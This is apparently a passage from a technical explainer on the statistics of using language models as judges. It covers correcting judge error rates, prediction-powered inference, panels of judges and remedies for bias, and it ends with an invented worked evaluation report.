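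The same calculation applies to pairwise comparison if people's votes count as the truth. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction. If the judge agrees with people in a fraction *a* of comparisons, the fraction of human votes still needed is 1 − (2*a* − 1)². GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench when ties were excluded, which gives 51%. It agreed with them roughly 70% of the time on closely matched chatbots, which gives 84%. A developer comparing two versions of the same model would therefore still need 840 human votes to get the precision of 1,000 votes without the judge.

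## Correcting and reporting a judge's results

A developer who has human votes on some of the pairs can use them to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. The correction addresses *systematic error*, which is a lean in one direction, such as a preference for the longer sentences that one system writes. More comparisons don't reduce this error. The correction doesn't address *random error*, which comes from chance in which pairs were tested and how the judge answered, and which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

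Suppose two systems are equally good, so the true win rate is 50%, but the judge's lean gives the new system 60%:

| Comparisons | Expected result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 900 | 60% | 56.8% to 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 59.0% to 61.0% |

With 100 comparisons, the interval is wide enough that the developer has reason to be careful. Increasing the number to 10,000 makes the result look very precise, but it is still ten points too high.

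### A judge with known error rates

Let *s* be the share of true wins that the judge recognises as wins, and *c* the share of true losses that it recognises as losses. A true win is a pair in which people prefer the new system's sentence. Leaving ties aside, the judge reports a win either when it recognises a true win or when it mistakes a true loss for one. If the true win rate is w:

observed rate = s × w + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

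Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With s = 0.9, c = 0.7 and an observed rate of 60%, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. In 100 pairs with 50 true wins, the judge correctly labels 45 of the wins and wrongly labels 15 of the losses as wins, so it reports 60 wins.

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, and its main example uses the same s and c. At those rates, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true win rate is 75%. The judge overstates win rates below that and understates those above it.

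### Where the error rates come from

The obvious way to find s and c is to have people label some of the pairs. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) tries to estimate a judge's error without human labels, using its verdicts on each pair in both orders. In the paper's simpler model, the judge errs independently each time with probability ε, whichever order the texts are in. The two verdicts then conflict with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and both are wrong with probability ε². If ε is 10%, the verdicts conflict on 18% of pairs and are both wrong on 1%.

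The assumption that a judge's errors in the two orders are independent is weak. A judge that prefers longer sentences will make the same mistake in both orders, so its two verdicts will agree and the mistake will not show. Human labels can reveal such errors.

The labelled pairs should also resemble the ones being judged, because error rates depend on the material. GPT-4 agreed with people far more often when two chatbots differed widely in quality than when they were close, so error rates from uneven pairs would make it look too reliable for comparing two versions of one system. Using another judge's error rates can be just as misleading. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

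*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much the rates can change even with the same judge and subject. When Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, its s + c − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. Using one set of rates for both models in these tests produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

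In an invented example, system X is right 60% of the time and system Y 55%. The judge has c = 0.8 for both, but s is 0.7 for X and 0.9 for Y, so it reports 50% for X and 58.5% for Y. If the developer applies Y's rates to both, the corrected figures are 43% for X and 55% for Y. The correction increases Y's false lead from 8.5 points to 12 because it divides every difference by s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here.

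### How much the interval widens

The correction also adds uncertainty, since s and c are themselves estimates. If the judge compares n pairs, and people have labelled m₁ true wins and m₀ true losses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − w)² × c(1 − c) / m₀ + w² × s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

In the example with an observed rate of 60%, suppose s and c are estimated from 100 true wins and 100 true losses. With 10,000 judge verdicts, the margin of error is one percentage point before correction and nine after, so the corrected interval runs from 41% to 59%. Even with unlimited verdicts, the corrected margin would be almost nine points.

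If those 200 human labels came from a random sample of the pairs, they would give a margin of about seven points on their own, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found that, for two evenly matched systems and a judge with equal s and c, both rates must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

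Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The example is a poor guide for close contests because its observed rate of 30% corrects to a true rate of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. For two evenly matched systems and the same judge, an interval ten points wide would require about 640 labels.

### When s + c is close to 1

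If s + c equals 1, the judge's measured win rate is the same whatever the true win rate is. A judge that flips a coin has s = c = 0.5 and gives a win rate of about 50%. A judge that always picks the new system has s = 1 and c = 0 and gives 100%. In both cases the verdicts carry no information about the true win rate, and the correction would divide by zero.

When s + c is just above 1, the correction exists but is very unstable. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, it multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. It would turn an observed rate of 45%, which could easily occur by chance, into an estimated true win rate of −50%.

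Some judges accept most feedback whether or not it is valid, and their accuracy can hide this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

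Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with s = 0.96 and c = 0.25 would be right about 91% of the time, less often than a program that accepted everything (92.5%). A low c matters most when the judge is used to compare systems. If 95% of one system's feedback is valid and 85% of another's, this judge would accept 95.0% of the first system's feedback and 92.9% of the second's, shrinking a ten-point difference to about two.

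Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest s of the 14 judges, 83.8%, and the highest c, 53.5%. Its s + c − 1 is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the judge in the example, so its verdicts are more useful for distinguishing good systems from bad ones, although Jain and colleagues describe it as struggling.

The team then jointly estimated every judge's s and c and every writer's share of valid feedback. With human labels for five writers, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every writer. This assumption held well enough here but failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

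### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating s and c. It uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on a much larger set:

estimate = judge's win rate on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the sample

Suppose a judge prefers the new system in 60% of 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the judge gives the new system 122 wins (61%) and people give it 104 (52%). The judge overstates the win rate on these pairs by nine percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51%.

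A tuned version controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the same as the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Suppose that in the sample the judge called 28 true losses wins and 10 true wins losses. The best λ is then 0.58, and the estimate is 52 + 0.58 × (60 − 61) = 51.4%. The same data give these results:

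| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 pairs | 60.0% | ±2.1 |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 52.0% | ±6.9 |
| Correction with s and c | 50.4% | ±9.4 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 51.0% | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 51.4% | ±5.6 |

The correction with s and c has the widest margin because it uses the human labels only to learn about the judge. It ignores that people preferred the new system in 52% of a random sample, which is direct evidence about the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the plain prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples, and that the tuned method is as precise as any such method can be when verdicts are only wins or losses.

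The gain over human labels alone is still modest. In the example, combining the judge's results with 200 human labels gives about the same precision as 311 human labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone on one set of tasks, compared with 91% to 93% for earlier versions of the method. The paper equates this with needing 60% fewer labels, but since the width falls with the square root of the number of labels, the saving should be about 28%. Better judges don't necessarily help much on open-ended chat, where GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in only 68% of comparisons in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026).

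Prediction-powered inference depends on the human sample having the same mix of wins and losses as the large set. Suppose the developer using the judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 reuses an old sample in which people preferred the new system 75% of the time. At that rate the judge's mistakes cancel out, so its average error on the sample is zero. The method would leave the observed 60% unchanged, although the true rate is 50%. The correction with s and c would still give 50%, as Lee and colleagues point out, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed.

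Drawing the human sample at random from the pairs in the current test avoids both problems and makes the tuned method the better choice. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human labels for the kinds of item on which the judge predicts those labels poorly. This can reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the analysis corrects for the items' unequal chances of selection. Leaderboards that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes need a further adjustment, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides.

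### Panels of judges

Another way to reduce error is to have several models judge each pair and take the majority verdict. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if all nine are biased toward longer sentences, they will tend to be wrong about the same pairs, and adding judges with the same bias won't help.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on three datasets with 100 human labels per item. They also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

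effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

On RewardBench, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5%. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

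A panel is still a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge to trust, because a developer needs human labels to identify the best one. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its members averaged 67.5%. Mixing model families doesn't guarantee independent errors, since each of the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's main test combined judges from different companies.

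When judges share a bias, changing the voting rule can help more than adding votes. A simple majority of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges identified only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges labelled invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Weighting judges by reliability

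Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method called BT-sigma, which infers how reliable each judge is without human labels. It extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge k a number σₖ. If the strengths of texts i and j are aᵢ and aⱼ, the predicted probability that judge k prefers i is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(aᵢ − aⱼ) / σₖ))

For two texts whose strengths differ by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 should prefer the stronger one with probability 88%, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 62%. The method finds the strengths and σ values that together best fit all the judges' stated probabilities, averaged over both orders. A judge whose probabilities closely fit a single ranking gets a small σ. When the method adjusts the strengths, it weights judge k's disagreement with the current ranking by 1/σₖ, so a judge with a small σ has more influence.

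Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight small open models on SummEval's news summaries. The average rank correlation with human scores was 45.2% when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 49.4% with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 50.5% with BT-sigma. Most of BT-sigma's gain over the ordinary model was on coherence. However, the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 50.4% with the ordinary model. BT-sigma was useful mainly because it about matched the best judge without anyone having to know which judge that was.

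The weights followed the judges' internal consistency even more closely than their agreement with people. On SummEval, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with human scores. A fixed bias produces no cycles, so BT-sigma could heavily weight a judge with such a bias. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges may survive in the final ranking. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide.

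In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but they too warn that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared a plain prompt and eight remedies on five judges. The main results cover four of the remedies. In *swapping*, the judge compares the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. With a *rubric*, the judge scores five criteria before giving its verdict, and with *reasoning*, it analyses the answers step by step. The *combined* method uses all three.

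The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with human labels compared with the plain prompt. It leaves out the rubric used alone, which made no significant difference except on LLMBar, where it lowered Llama's agreement by eight points.

| Judge | MT-Bench: swapping | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swapping | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
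| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Reasoning was the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement, but only Claude's gains were large. After correction for the number of tests, three improvements on MT-Bench were significant: those from the combined method for Claude and Gemini Flash, and from reasoning for Claude.

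Soumik advises against swapping the order of the answers on tests like LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. But swapping lowers accuracy there largely because of the scoring. LLMBar has no ties, so when the verdict changes with the order, the pair is marked wrong, while a single verdict on the same pair would be right about half the time. If a win rate counts a tie as half a win, this loss disappears on average. The advice therefore applies to someone who needs a decision on every pair, not to someone comparing two systems overall.

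No remedy reliably removed the judges' preferences about presentation. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which is still strong. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge. For Markdown, removing the formatting before judging is free and probably more effective.

Gemini Flash with the combined method had the highest agreement on MT-Bench, at 71.0%. Claude reached 69.5% with the same method at about 15 times the price. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is nearly five points, so the two may be equally good, but Gemini Flash would still be preferable because it is cheaper.

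### A worked report

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new sentence-writing system, X, is better than the old one, Y. Each system writes one sentence for each of the same 1,000 sets of words. The developer decides in advance that a complete sentence beats an incomplete one, and that the judge will compare only pairs where both sentences are complete. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
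|---|---|
| Full coverage | X 94.0%, Y 91.0%; difference 3.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2) |
| Matching rule | All words present as lemmas; "sewing machine" does not count as *sew* |
| Complete sentences | Both systems 860 sets, only X 80, only Y 50, neither 10 |
| Judge | GPT-5.2, with its full dated version name; temperature and dates of use stated; neither system is from OpenAI |
| Prompt | "Which sentence describes a more natural everyday scene? Ignore order and length. Give a one-sentence reason, then answer A, B or tie." |
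| Judge's verdicts, both orders | X wins 380, Y wins 270, judge's own ties 60, conflicts between orders 150 |
| Unreadable replies | None after one repeat |
| Uncorrected score for X | 56.4% (53.5% to 59.3%), ties and conflicts as half a win |
| Human sample | 200 of the 860 pairs, drawn at random; three people per pair, authors and judge's verdicts hidden; majority verdict, otherwise a tie |
| Human verdicts | X wins 84, Y wins 78, ties 38; all three people agreed on 118 pairs |
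| Judge on the same 200 pairs | X wins 90, Y wins 62, ties and conflicts 48 |
| Corrected score for X | 51.1% (45.8% to 56.5%), tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Score with coverage included | 52.5% (47.7% to 57.2%) |

On the 200 pairs that people labelled, they gave X a score of 51.5% and the judge gave it 57.0%. On the other 660 pairs, the judge gave X 56.2%. With λ = 0.47, the corrected estimate is 51.5 + 0.47 × (56.2 − 57.0) = 51.1%. The last row adds the other 140 word sets, where a sentence wins if it is the only complete one and each gets half a win if neither is complete.

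X includes all the required words more often. The human sample doesn't support the judge's apparent finding that X's sentences are also more natural. The judge chose X in 12 of the 78 pairs where people preferred Y, but chose Y in only 6 of the 84 where people preferred X. The developer could look through those 18 pairs for a cause, such as longer sentences from X.

The row on how often people agreed matters because a majority verdict can come from a close vote. In the software texts that He and colleagues studied, raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of the items, depending on the benchmark. Unreadable replies have their own row because they are sometimes common. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the judges' outputs were missing or didn't match the required format, and repairing most of them reduced the largest error of a simple majority vote from 14.8% to 4.8%.

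If people labelled all 860 pairs, the margin of error on naturalness would fall from 5.3 points to about 3. A true score of 51% would still be too close to 50% to show which system is better, so the developer would need more word sets as well as more labels.
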